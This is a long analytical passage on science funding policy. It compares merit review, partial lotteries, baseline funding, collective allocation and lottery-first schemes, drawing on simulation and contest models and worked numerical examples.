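Even when reviewers are short-sighted, choosing the best visible projects may be the right policy for a while. In another invented example, a funder awards two grants a year. Reviewers know of one hill with six unused projects, worth 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 units, and everything else they can see is worth 1. A blind draw has a one in five chance of finding a similar hill, which yields 10 units and reveals projects worth 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 for the following year. Otherwise it yields 1. A blind draw therefore yields 2.8 units on average.

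The table shows the average running total under three policies.

| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grants by merit | 19 | 34 | 45 | 47 | 49 | 51 |
| One grant by merit, one blind draw | 12.8 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 46.3 | 56.5 | 66.2 |
| Merit while good projects are visible, otherwise blind draws | 19 | 34 | 45 | 50.6 | 60.3 | 71.4 |

Over three years, merit alone yields 45 units and the mixture about 35.8. The mixture gets 27 from the known hill and 8.4 from the draws, plus a little because an early find sometimes gives the merit grant a better choice in the third year. Merit alone uses up the hill by the end of that year and collects only 2 units a year after that. Over six years, it yields 51 units, while the mixture yields at least 61.8 even if the funder never follows up a new hill, and averages 66.2 with follow-up. A funder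 that has to show results after three years would therefore prefer merit alone, while one that can wait six years would prefer the mixture. Avin's comparisons run for 50 years, which gives exploration plenty of time to produce results.

The funder in the last row also uses the known hill first, but it never falls behind either of the other policies, so choosing the best projects first does not cause the loss. This funder does better because it switches to blind draws once the visible projects are poor, and returns to merit whenever a draw finds something good. Peer review in Avin's model cannot switch in this way because it treats unfamiliar projects as if they had no value, and rejects them all even when the familiar ones are nearly worthless.

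A real funder would find the switch harder, because it would have to recognise that a topic was running out, which its reviewers might be slow to admit, and guess the odds of a blind draw succeeding. The example also favours exploration, since a failed draw loses the funder at most the value of one leftover project. If failed draws yielded nothing, the mixture would still match merit alone over six years as long as one draw in ten found a hill. With much worse odds, the funder should keep to the projects it can see.

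### Are there many projects that nobody can judge?

The case for drawing blind assumes that reviewers have nothing useful to say about many of the projects they receive. Bedessem (2019), in *Should we fund research randomly?*, disputes this. Bedessem, a philosopher at the University of Lyon 3, identifies two arguments for lotteries that rest on how research works. The "explorer" argument, which is Avin's, holds that reviewers cannot assess very novel projects. According to the "equally-good" argument, many proposals are so close in value that reviewers have no good reason to prefer one to another. Bedessem thinks both fail for the same reason, and argues as follows:

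1. Scientific activities serve aims that nest inside larger aims. A researcher lights a match to light a burner, uses the burner in an experiment and does the experiment to find a therapy. Following the philosopher Hasok Chang, Bedessem calls such a network a "system of practice".
2. One activity can serve several of these systems. In work published in 1941, Beadle and Tatum grew a mould without certain nutrients to find out how genes relate to enzymes. They chose vitamins that mattered to food companies, so their method was also useful for measuring vitamins in food.
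3. The interest of a project depends on how many theoretical, experimental, technical and social aims it serves.
4. These networks are dense, so few projects are so isolated that nobody can estimate their interest.
5. Reviewers who traced all the connections could, at least in principle, also rank proposals that look equally good.

Bedessem concludes that a lottery is not the best rule in theory, because it ignores information that a funder could use. Bedessem accepts that a lottery might still be the best available option if nobody can design a practical way to collect that information.

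Most of the argument depends on the claim that few projects are isolated, which Bedessem offers only as a reasonable supposition. The history of Beadle and Tatum's experiment shows that a project can have many connections, but one successful experiment cannot show how common this is. In terms of Avin's model, the claim means that the vision range is longer than two or three tiles, perhaps because reviewers can follow connections that a two-dimensional map leaves out. If that is right, the vision-range experiment suggests that peer review would lose less, or not at all. The two sides therefore disagree about the length of the vision range, which neither has measured.

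The best reply to Bedessem is that we can know who would use a result without knowing whether a project will produce one. *Breaking the grant cycle* argues that merit is hard to predict because many factors contribute to it and those factors change quickly, which is also true for well-connected projects. Harald zur Hausen's work, for example, was connected to the research on herpes viruses because both addressed the same cancer, and anyone could see why finding the cause would matter. But most researchers thought zur Hausen was looking for the wrong virus, and counting his project's connections would not have corrected their mistake.

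This reply does not justify the assumption that reviewers know nothing about unfamiliar work. Avin calls the sharp boundary between visible and invisible projects simplistic and would prefer to model reviewers whose estimates become less accurate and more biased with distance, but left this out because it would need much more computing. Avin also makes the modest claim that such models clarify how exploration and expert judgement each contribute and how a funder must trade one against the other. If reviewers have even rough knowledge of unfamiliar projects, Bedessem's criticism applies most strongly to a pure lottery, which ignores everything they know, and less to triage, which keeps their judgement for familiar work.

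Bedessem's argument also counts against ordinary peer review, because a small panel from one discipline will miss connections to other fields and to social needs. Bedessem instead proposes that all researchers, and possibly members of the public, list the projects they want within the available budget, and that the funder support those on the most lists. But this would add little in Avin's model, because the simulated reviewers already know everything that past and present researchers know about the map, and they still lose at two and three tiles. Voting would help only if the voters could judge projects unlike anything researchers have tried, or if real panels fall far short of Avin's well-informed reviewers, which is quite likely. Bedessem also accepts that some rare subjects, which Gillies wanted a lottery to protect, could disappear if they failed to win support from other fields.

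## Would an equal sum for everyone beat a lottery?

A lottery is only one way to fund research without judging proposals. Another is baseline funding, in which the funder gives every researcher an equal sum without a competition. Many governments have done something similar, through block grants to universities, since long before any agency tried a lottery. Avin's simulation doesn't include baseline funding. Its closest rule is oldboys, which admits no newcomers.

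Sakamoto, an evolutionary biologist, criticized Avin's model mainly for this omission and for assuming that losers leave at once and newcomers start at random places. In Sakamoto's own model, the funder can use either a lottery or baseline funding, losers have some time before they leave, and newcomers may come from inside the field.

### Sharing out the money

The map has 101 by 101 tiles and four hills, plus a small random bump on every tile. Twenty hill climbers start at random places. In each step the funder hands out 50 units of resource, and one unit funds the investigation of one tile on average. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, so a researcher with one unit may investigate two or three tiles in a step, or none. Each investigation collects 90% of the tile's significance.

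| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Researchers in the field | 20 |
| *R* | Units of resource in each step | 50 |
| *p* | Share of the resource that the funder awards by competition | 0 to 1 |
| *N_c* | Researchers who win competitive money | 5 |
| *N_n* | Researchers who get non-competitive money | 5 for a lottery, 20 for baseline funding |
| *d* | Idle steps in a row after which a researcher leaves | 2 |
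| *q* | Influx rate, the chance that a newcomer comes from another field | 0 to 1 |

The competitive money goes to the five researchers who collected the most significance in the previous step. The rest goes to *N_n* researchers drawn at random, or to everyone if *N_n* is 20. Each winner receives:

- *pR* / *N_c* units from the competition
- (1 − *p*)*R* / *N_n* units from the non-competitive money

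A researcher who qualifies for both gets both. If *p* is 0.5, each of the five top performers gets 5 units. A lottery then gives 5 units each to five researchers and nothing to the other 15, while baseline funding gives each of the 20 researchers 1.25 units.

When a researcher leaves, the influx rate *q* determines where the replacement starts. With probability *q*, the replacement comes from another field and starts on a random tile. Otherwise, the replacement starts on the same tile as a randomly chosen current researcher, like a student who continues a supervisor's work. Avin's model corresponds to *q* = 1.

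Competition in this model rewards past results, whereas Avin's reviewers judge the proposed project. Sakamoto argues that the difference matters little because both methods send money to topics already known to be productive.

### When equal shares win

Sakamoto averaged 1,000 runs for each setting and measured how much of the map's total significance the researchers had found.

| Influx rate | Best competitive share with a lottery | Best competitive share with baseline funding | Comparison |
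|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Little difference |
| *q* between 0.2 and 1 | About 0.5 or more | Rises with *q* | Lottery level or slightly ahead |
| *q* between 0 and 0.2 | Falls from 1 to about 0.5 by *q* = 0.05 | Rises with *q* | Baseline funding clearly ahead |
| *q* = 0 | 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 early on, 0.2 to 0.4 later | Baseline funding ahead except at the very start |

At *q* = 1, a mixture worked well, as Avin also found. When the funder awarded nearly everything by competition, researchers quickly used up the hills they had found and were slow to find the others. They found all the hills early when it awarded very little that way, but exploited them slowly. A lottery and an equal sum worked about equally well for the non-competitive part, because newcomers kept arriving all over the map.

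At *q* = 0, each departure removes one location from the field and duplicates another, so high turnover gathers everyone in a few places. A lottery causes many departures, and the researchers who keep winning are often far from any hill. The best policy of this kind had no lottery and awarded everything by competition. Baseline funding kept most researchers in the field and therefore spread out, while competitive money went to those who had reached a hill.

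Baseline funding may merely have preserved the variety that the program created by scattering researchers at the start. A field with no outsiders might never have had that variety. Sakamoto tested this with a longer version in which a new hill appears at a random place whenever the remaining significance runs low. Sakamoto started measuring after 1,000 steps, when the starting positions no longer mattered. Baseline funding still did better than the lottery at influx rates below about 0.1, and the lottery did slightly better above about 0.2.

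Sakamoto also considered a funder that has fixed its competitive share and must choose between baseline funding and a lottery for the rest. At low influx rates, replacing baseline funding with a lottery cut the rate of discovery by more than half in the worst cases. At high rates, it sometimes helped, but by less than 15%. Since nobody knows the influx rate of most fields, Sakamoto recommends baseline funding as the safer general policy. Combining the two brought no benefit, as the best policy nearly always paired competition with only one of them.

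This is a sensible way to choose under ignorance, but it relies on the influx rate being low in many real fields. A funder could count how many new researchers trained elsewhere, but that would not give *q* exactly, because an outsider may join a popular topic and a home-trained researcher may leave their supervisor's topic. The model starts each newcomer on either a random tile or an existing researcher's exact position, while most real newcomers probably start somewhere between the two.

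The map also favours baseline funding. With four hills, a random tile is typically about 25 tiles from the nearest summit, compared with about five on Avin's map, which has roughly 100 hills. Sakamoto found that wider hills reduced the advantage of baseline funding because researchers had less empty ground to cross, and many more hills might do the same. Sakamoto got similar results with two, four and six hills, but even six hills are far less dense than Avin's.

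### How long a researcher lasts

The advantage of equal shares comes from how long they keep a researcher going who is not winning competitive money. Sakamoto worked this out exactly. Let *α* be the chance that such a researcher does no research in a given step:

*α* = (1 − *N_n*/*N*) + (*N_n*/*N*) × exp(−(1 − *p*)*R*/*N_n*)

The first part is the chance of losing the draw. The second is the chance of winning it but, through bad luck, investigating no tile. A researcher leaves after *d* idle steps in a row, and the average wait for that is:

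*τ* = (1 − *α*^*d*) / (*α*^*d* × (1 − *α*))

When *d* is 2, this simplifies to (1 + *α*)/*α*². With *p* = 0.5 and five lottery winners, *α* is 0.75 + 0.25 × exp(−5), or about 0.752. The researcher therefore lasts about 1.752/0.565 = 3.1 steps. With equal shares nobody loses a draw, so *α* is exp(−1.25), or about 0.287, and the researcher lasts about 15.7 steps.

| Researchers who get non-competitive money | Units each | Chance of an idle step | Average steps before replacement | Average tiles investigated by then |
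|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 54% | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 29% | 15.7 | 19.6 |

All three policies cost the same, an average of 1.25 units per researcher per step. Equal shares pay for five times as many tiles as the five-winner lottery before the researcher leaves, so a researcher on empty ground is much more likely to reach a hill. A bigger budget would hardly help the lottery. Even if the funder put all 50 units into the draw, three-quarters of the researchers would still get nothing in each step, and the average would stay at 3.1.

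Sakamoto proved that *τ* rises with the number of winners for any budget, field size and value of *d*, provided some of the money is non-competitive. The formula does not involve the map, so Sakamoto thinks the case for baseline funding should hold for many kinds of landscape. But the formula only shows that researchers stay longer. Whether a field benefits depends on who would replace them, and at high influx rates the replacements are slightly more useful.

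The size of the benefit also depends on how soon a researcher without money has to leave. If *d* were 5, the five-winner lottery would keep a researcher for about 12.8 steps, nearly as long as equal shares do when *d* is 2. Many academics have a university salary and can survive several failed applications, although their research may slow down. The model also leaves out retirement. If a step is a year, 15.7 steps is a reasonable part of a career, but if a step is a five-year grant, 15.7 steps is longer than anyone works.

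*Talent vs Luck* (2018) also ranks equal shares first, using a very different model with no map or research projects. A thousand simulated people each start with 10 units of capital and have a 40-year career. A lucky event doubles a person's capital with a probability equal to their talent, and an unlucky event halves it. A funder hands out 10,000 units every five years. The paper ranks ways of dividing this money by how many of the most talented sixth or so finish with more capital than they started with.

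| Who gets the money | Talented people who finish ahead | Chance of getting money at least once in eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, equally | 98% | 100% |
| A random half | 97% | 99.6% |
| A random quarter | 88% | 90% |
| A random tenth | 67% | 57% |
| The richest half | 61% | |
| The richest quarter | 45% | |
| Nobody | 30% | |

The last column, which follows from the odds of each draw, suggests why equal shares do so well. Grants count towards a person's final capital, and each equal share is 10 units, the same as each person's starting capital, so most people who get any money finish ahead. The model shows that rewarding past success can mean rewarding luck, but because it treats money received as success, it is weak evidence that equal shares lead to better research.

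### What a small sum can buy

In Sakamoto's model, 20 researchers with 1.25 units each do as much work as five researchers with 5 units each. Sakamoto acknowledges that this could be wrong, because a very small sum may not pay for any research. Suppose a researcher needs at least 2 units in a step to do anything and cannot save. An equal share of 1.25 units then buys nothing, and everyone outside the top five leaves after two steps. With the five-winner lottery they stay for 3.1 steps, and with a ten-winner lottery, which pays 2.5 units each, they stay for 5.3. When few newcomers come from outside, the funder should therefore spread the non-competitive money as widely as the minimum cost of a project allows.

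Vaesen and Katzav (2017), in *How much would each researcher receive*, estimated equal shares by dividing the government research money that universities win in competitions, excluding money for large shared facilities, by the number of academics at assistant professor level or above, or the equivalent. Over five years, each academic would get about $507,000 in the Netherlands, $599,000 in the United States and $364,000 in the United Kingdom. On average, academics could employ as many doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers as they do now and still have money for travel and equipment, from about $143,000 in the United Kingdom on the lower estimate to $418,000 in the United States.

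These averages hide differences between fields. For the Netherlands, Vaesen and Katzav also calculated shares that vary with the cost of research, from $290,000 in cheap subjects such as law to $715,000 in expensive ones such as the physical sciences. They suggest that groups of five could pool their money, which would help with costs too large for one share.

Their figures are for a funder that shares out all the competitive money, but under Sakamoto's best policies the funder usually shares out only part of it. With *p* = 0.5, a Dutch academic would be sure of only about $51,000 a year. A doctoral student there costs about $39,000 a year, which leaves $12,000 for everything else. An American academic would have about $60,000, just enough for one postdoctoral researcher. That would support a theorist or a small project, but not a laboratory with several staff.

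Sakamoto's model could also overstate what a funder loses by dividing up large grants, since these may produce less per dollar than medium-sized ones. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews 19 studies comparing grant size with later publications or citations. In 17, larger grants brought no benefit, did worse, or brought diminishing gains above some threshold. The threshold varied widely. In one group of American biomedical grants, output rose only modestly above about $300,000, while in a group of mental health grants, returns began to diminish only above about $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large. Defenders of large grants argue that some projects need a critical mass of people and equipment.

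Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, looked for new ideas instead of citations. For 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine, they counted how often the recipients' papers carried "emerging keywords", the index terms whose use was growing fastest at the time. For grants of up to 5 million yen (very roughly $45,000), the numbers of papers and emerging keywords rose in proportion to total spending. Larger grants produced fewer of both per yen.

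The method favours small grants, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that small grants produce work in proportion to their size. Ohniwa and colleagues credited each grant with every paper they could match to its lead researcher over the next six years, regardless of who funded the paper. A small grant to somebody who would have published anyway therefore looks very productive. The researchers excluded papers written only by other team members, which matters more for large grants. The recipients had also won competitions that rejected 70% to 90% of applicants, so the figures do not show what equal sums for everyone would achieve.

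### Letting researchers pass money on

Equal shares ignore any knowledge researchers have about who could use more money. Bollen, Crandall and colleagues (2013), in *Collective allocation of science funding*, propose a way to use that knowledge without review panels. Every scientist gets an equal sum each year and has to give a fixed fraction of everything they receive to other scientists of their choice. If *B* is the equal sum and *F* the fraction, the rules are:

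- money received this year = *B* + donations that others made last year
- money passed on this year = *F* × money received this year

In their example, *B* is $100,000 and *F* is one half. A scientist who gets $200,000 in donations has $300,000, spends $150,000 on research and passes on the other $150,000. A scientist with no donations has $100,000 and can spend $50,000 on research. Popular scientists therefore get more money and more say over where the rest of the money goes.

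*F* plays much the same role as the competitive share in Sakamoto's model. Each scientist is guaranteed (1 − *F*)*B* to spend, and once the donations have settled, spending averages *B* per scientist. Colleagues' opinions therefore determine who gets a fraction *F* of the budget, and the rest is baseline funding.

Bollen and colleagues simulated the scheme for 867,872 scientists, assuming that people would donate to those they had cited in the previous five years. They compared the results with actual grants from the National Science Foundation and the NIH for the 65,610 scientists whose names they could match. The two distributions had a similar shape, with a few scientists getting very large amounts. Bollen and colleagues also describe the individual levels of funding as "highly similar", but the correlation between a scientist's simulated and actual funding was only 0.27, so one explains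 about 7% of the variation in the other. The scheme would give much of the money to different people, and the simulation doesn't measure whether they would do better research.

It is also unclear whether the scheme would encourage exploration. Citations go to published work, so donations that followed citations would tend to go to familiar topics, as competitive money does in Sakamoto's model. But the scheme could protect the minority programmes Gillies worried about. If 5% of a field's scientists work on an unpopular approach and donate only to each other, they keep 5% of the money whatever everybody else thinks of them, whereas a panel might give them nothing.

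A later version of the proposal, *Rethinking Resource Allocation in Science* (Bollen, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), could weaken that protection. It would stop scientists from donating to people they have published with or who share their institution, and would use software to find and punish groups that pass money around among themselves. These rules are meant to prevent fraud, but most members of a small research programme may have worked together, and their honest support for one another could look like collusion.

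Bollen and colleagues reject equal shares on their own, because some research is more promising and some costs more. They would leave expensive facilities to the existing system or let scientists donate to them as joint projects. They also expect the scheme to direct more donations to researchers who publicise their work. They therefore recommend small trials alongside existing grants. By 2019, the Dutch parliament had approved a motion directing the national science funders to experiment with new ways of allocating money.

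## How does the selection rule change what researchers propose and what applying costs?

A funder's selection rule affects whether real researchers apply, how long they spend on a proposal and which question they choose. The landscape models instead assume that researchers propose the same next project under any rule and that writing the proposal takes no time or effort.

*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers in various disciplines take about 25 to 50 days to write one proposal. At success rates of 10% to 25%, a research community spends 100 to 500 days for each project that wins. An Australian study cited in the paper attributed 85% of the total cost of competition to applicants, 10% to reviewing and decisions, and 5% to administration. Most such figures are researchers' own estimates and may be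 inaccurate, but in extreme cases this hardly matters. One private call for computer science research drew 1,090 applications for two awards worth a total of $120,000. If the average application cost more than $110 to write, the applicants together spent more than the funder gave away.

### Proposals as bids

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, use the economic theory of contests to explain the effort that goes into applying. In these contests, everyone spends effort but only some people win a prize. The funder in their model wants the best ideas but can see only proposals, which have no further use once it has chosen.

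| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Scientific value of a researcher's project | 0.25 to 1, with low values more common |
| *v₀* | Private reward for winning, such as promotion | 0 or 0.25 |
| *x* | Strength of the proposal | Chosen by the researcher |
| *c* | Cost of writing it, in lost research | *x*²/*v* |
| *k* | Share of that cost the writer recovers by sharpening the idea | 1/3 |
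| *p* | Share of researchers the funder can support | 15% or 45% |

The cost formula makes it easier to write a strong proposal about a good idea than about a poor one. Each researcher chooses *x* to maximise (*v₀* + *v*) × (chance of funding) − (1 − *k*)*c*. They therefore keep improving the proposal until the next small improvement costs as much as it gains:

(*v₀* + *v*) × (rise in the chance of funding) = (1 − *k*) × (rise in the writing cost)

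The chance of funding depends on how strong everyone else's proposals are, so the model looks for an equilibrium, where nobody would gain by changing only their own proposal. This is easiest to find if reviewers rank proposals perfectly:

1. The funder supports the best projects, down to a value *v\**.
2. Winners must write proposals strong enough that a researcher at *v\** would gain nothing by matching them. If the proposals were weaker, somebody just below *v\** would outbid them, and anything stronger would be wasted work.
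3. The strength they all need, *x\**, therefore satisfies *v₀* + *v\** = (1 − *k*)*x\**²/*v\**.
4. Researchers below *v\** do not apply.

In the main example, *v\** is 1 − 0.75√*p*. Consider a researcher whose project is worth 0.76, which is better than 90% of projects, and who has no private reward to win. If the funder can support 45% of researchers, *v\** is 0.50, and this researcher loses 0.32 units of research to writing, for a net gain of 0.44. If the funder can support only 15%, *v\** rises to 0.71. The researcher still wins but loses 0.66 to writing, for a net gain of 0.10. With fewer grants, the strongest excluded rival has a better project and would write a better proposal, so every winner has to write a better one too. As the number of grants falls towards one, the research lost to writing a winning proposal approaches the full value of the project.

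A partial lottery changes this calculation. Suppose a share *q* of researchers qualifies for a draw and the funder still supports a share *p*. A place in the draw is worth only *p*/*q* as much as a grant, and the weakest qualifier has a poorer project than the weakest winner of a competition would. Both changes reduce the effort worth spending. The condition becomes:

(*p*/*q*)(*v₀* + *v\**) = (1 − *k*)*x\**²/*v\**

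The table applies these formulas to the example, still with perfect reviewers. Waste is the writing cost that nobody recovers.

| Rule | Strength needed | Value per grant | Waste per grant | Net gain | Net gain if *v₀* is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, 45% funded | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Competition, 15% funded | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 45% qualify, 15% drawn | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

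With 15% funded, the lottery produces 0.15 units less value per grant than the competition, but also 0.25 units less waste. Waste per grant in the lottery depends on how many researchers qualify, not on how many win. If the funder halves the number of grants, a place in the draw is worth half as much, so each qualifier spends half as much and total waste also halves. Most researchers would prefer the lottery too, because only about the top 7%, half of those who would win the competition, do better in the competition.

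The last column shows the effect of career rewards. They make everyone work harder on proposals without changing who wins. With these rewards and a 15% success rate, the programme takes more from science than it contributes.

Gross and Bergstrom did not base their model's settings on data, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. Their main results also allow for reviewers who struggle to rank the best proposals. These ranking errors reduce waste, because researchers have little reason to polish a proposal if reviewers won't notice, but the net gain still falls when grants become very scarce.

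Two real cases are evidence that the prize drives applicants' effort. In 2012, two divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced two one-stage competitions a year with a single two-stage one, partly to save applicants' time, but the total workload barely fell. In 2014, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its application, and researchers spent more time on it. Both cases fit the model, though some of the extra time in Australia may have gone into learning the new form.

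### Is the writing really wasted?

The model counts any part of the writing cost that writers do not recover as waste, but other people may benefit from that work. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) makes this objection, according to *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024). If improving a proposal produces ideas or clearer explanations that others can use, a lottery may not be better overall. In the example above, the competition would match the lottery if these wider benefits came to about 28% of the cost of writing, on top of the third that writers recover. That seems high for documents that only a few reviewers read, but nobody has measured it.

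Applicants may also improve the research itself while they prepare to apply. Carnehl and colleagues discuss a model by Augias and Perez-Richet in which this takes effort. In that model, a funder that wants only exceptional projects does best to set a high, fixed threshold and hold no lottery, because guaranteed funding above the threshold gives applicants more reason to reach it. Whether a lottery helps therefore depends partly on whether applicants spend their time on the research plan or on presentation.

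A lottery can also get more work out of applicants as a group. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) finds that an organiser who wants the most total effort should set a threshold and award prizes at random among entrants above it. The example from the contest model is consistent with this. For every 1,000 researchers, the 15% competition produces 150 proposals of strength 0.87, or 130 units of strength in total. The lottery produces 450 proposals of strength 0.35, or 158 units, and puts less total burden on applicants because the early improvements to a proposal are easy.

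### Which questions are worth proposing?

The rule can also change what researchers want to study. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, assume that scientists value a study by how much it changes people's beliefs. Its expected value is the average change in belief across the possible results, weighted by the probability of each result. Grant reviewers use their own probabilities to judge a study before it is done, while researchers who expect review afterward, as with journals, can choose studies using the probabilities they themselves assign.

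Suppose an experiment will settle whether a claim is true. One researcher is 90% sure that it is, while everyone else gives it a 10% chance. Under one measure the model allows, the experiment's value to each colleague is the square of the distance between their old belief and the truth.

1. If the claim is true, each colleague moves from 10% to 100%, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. If it is false, they move from 10% to zero, which is worth 0.01.
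2. The researcher expects the study to be worth 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73.
3. Grant reviewers expect 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.
4. On a rival question, where everyone thinks the odds are even, either result is worth 0.25.

A researcher thinking only about publication would test an unpopular claim. Journal reviewers see the result, so the researcher can benefit from knowing, or believing, something that others do not. A researcher who needs a grant would instead choose a question on which opinion is evenly split, because grant reviewers expect a study of the unpopular claim only to confirm what they already think. Harald zur Hausen faced this problem when he doubted that a herpes virus caused cervical cancer.

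Researchers who want to publish do best with claims that their colleagues doubt but have not ruled out. If colleagues are almost certain of the answer, they will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke unless the experiment is decisive.

The instructions given to reviewers also affect what researchers propose. In Gross and Bergstrom's example, 70% of a field is sure that there is no life on Mars, 30% is equally sure that there is, and a mission could settle the question. Reviewers who consider only what they themselves would learn value the mission at zero, because each expects to be proved right. If they consider what the whole field would learn, the 70% expect three in ten colleagues to change their minds and the 30% expect seven in ten to do so, for an average value of 0.42. A funder could therefore get more proposals that resolve controversies by telling reviewers to consider the whole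 field. This would not help a lone dissenter, because reviewers would expect the research to change only the dissenter's mind.

Interviews in the Netherlands suggest that applicants behave cautiously. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compares five project grants with three Spinoza prizes, which fund researchers without a project proposal. In this very small sample, the grant proposals contained risky elements, but only where failure would not endanger the whole project, and interviewees attributed this to peer review. Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey of researchers with emergency Covid-19 grants, in which 44% said that with steady, unrestricted funding they would pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

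Under a pure lottery, reviewers' beliefs no longer affect who gets money, so the researcher in the invented case could propose the unpopular claim without reducing the chance of a grant. Under a partial lottery, the unpopular project enters the draw if reviewers reject only incompetent work, but still fails if they reject projects they expect to teach them little. A draw that only breaks ties at the funding line would change little, since a proposal must first score well enough to reach that line. Avin's triage rule could lead applicants with weak conventional projects to present them as unfamiliar if unfamiliar projects had better odds. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), which proposes a method for running partial lotteries, suggests that applicants may take more risks if chance could get them funded, but does not test this.

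More unpopular proposals would not necessarily be better. The model describes what researchers will choose to propose, but it cannot be used to determine who is right. In the invented case, funding the dissenter teaches the field more than funding the even-odds question only if such dissenters are right more than 30% of the time, which is more than three times the 10% chance reviewers give them.

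As long as jobs and promotions depend on publications, researchers also have a reason to choose safe projects however funders award grants, including by lottery. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, assume that the scientific community sees researchers' results but not how hard they worked or how much risk they took. It therefore cannot tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because the researcher did little work. To encourage hard work, the community rewards discoveries and gives little for failures, which leads researchers who worry about their livelihoods to choose safe projects.

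### Drawing lots before anyone writes a proposal

Applicants write full proposals before the draw in both the contest model's lottery and a tie-breaking lottery, but under a lottery-first scheme only those who win the draw write one. In *Rethink funding by putting the lottery first*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2023) compared the lottery-first scheme with three existing kinds of scheme, using GrantInq, a simulator they built at the University of Lübeck.

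In *GrantInq*, Luebber describes a program that lets the user set the budget, the size of each grant, the number of applicants, the number of stages and the spread of quality among ideas. The user can also divide applicants into two groups and make one less likely to apply. Each reviewer's score is the true quality of an idea plus an error. The size and direction of the error can depend on the applicant's group and on the idea's quality, so the program can represent reviewers who mark down groundbreaking work. The program combines the scores and either ranks the proposals or accepts everything above a fixed standard.

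These are the results for a budget of 10 million, from Times Higher Education's *Research grant simulator says funding lotteries are best* (2023):

| Scheme | Modelled on | Cost to those involved | Winners from disadvantaged groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage review | US National Institutes of Health | Not reported | About 18% |
| Two-stage review | European Research Council | Not reported | About 18% |
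| Tie-breaking lottery | Swiss National Science Foundation | 1.1 million | About 14% |
| Lottery-first scheme | The researchers' own proposal | 460,000 | About 37% |

The lottery-first scheme also left 1.35 million of the budget unspent, probably because its reviewers apply a fixed standard instead of filling a set number of places. Too few of the applicants who win the draw may meet that standard. Even so, the scheme's cost is about 5% of the money awarded, compared with 11% for the tie-breaking scheme if that scheme spends its whole budget.

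The saving comes largely from having fewer full proposals to write and review. GrantInq takes the hours per proposal as an input, whereas in the contest model people work harder when more is at stake. A lottery-first scheme would save effort even in the contest model. If the funder drew a third of all researchers at random and then supported the best 45% of those, it would fund 15% overall, with the same value and waste per grant as the partial lottery in the earlier table. Applicants would write a third as many proposals, each one stronger. Drawing first would still have an advantage over the partial lottery because reviewers would have fewer proposals to read, and the contest model leaves out their time.

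The difference between groups in the simulation depends on how much bias the user puts in. According to Krach, bias builds up over the competitive stages, so a draw at the end comes too late to correct it. The same bias also reduces a group's share of grants more when review is stricter. Suppose that a group makes up 40% of applicants and reviewers mark its members down by half a standard deviation. The group gets 29% of the grants if half of the other applicants pass, but 20% if only a tenth do. A draw at the start lets reviewers be less strict, because they have fewer people to turn down. Oddly, the tie-breaking scheme did worse than ordinary review, although a fair draw among tied proposals cannot add bias. The simulated schemes must differ in other ways too, so the draw alone may not account for the whole gap.

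Luebber and colleagues report that all four schemes improved the quality of the grants selected. In the lottery-first scheme, all of that improvement must come from the later review, since the draw ignores quality. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and those about error and bias still need data. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* describes a German funding line that has since tried the lottery-first scheme.

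### Who applies when entry is easy?

A common objection to lotteries is that they encourage less talented researchers to apply. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* lists this among the arguments against them, along with the claim that they reward the less deserving.

Carnehl and colleagues describe an economic model by Adda and Ottaviani in which researchers know their own merit, applying is costly and reviewers make errors. Researchers apply only if their chance of success justifies the cost. Accurate review keeps weak candidates away because they expect to fail. As chance plays a larger part in the decision, merit affects the odds less and more weak candidates apply. Adda and Ottaviani found support for this in data from the European Research Council, which divided its budget between fields according to demand. The data concern errors in review,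 however, not deliberate lotteries.

Extra applicants can also use up what a lottery saves. Suppose a funder awards 100 grants by lottery, each worth $100,000 to its winner, and applying takes $5,000 worth of a person's time. Applying is worthwhile while the odds of winning are better than one in twenty, so up to 2,000 people will apply, together spending $10 million worth of time, the full value of the grants. If applying takes only $50 worth of time, the funder will probably run out of eligible people long before the total reaches that level. Little is then wasted, but the winners are a random sample of whoever is eligible, and only the eligibility rules protect against bad projects.

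The contest model partly answers the objection, because it already includes the loss from funding weaker projects and the partial lottery still comes out ahead. In the main example, a pure lottery with no proposals would do even better, yielding an average value of 0.5 with no waste. But this depends on every project being worth at least 0.25 and on the number of researchers being fixed. If an equal number of people joined with worthless projects, the average would fall to 0.25, below the partial lottery's net gain of 0.28. The partial lottery would keep that gain if reviewers held to the same standard, since in this model a strong proposal for a worthless idea takes too much effort to write. In reality, some people are good at making weak ideas sound convincing. Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that a lottery could also attract people with unconventional views or put off those who succeed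 under the present system.

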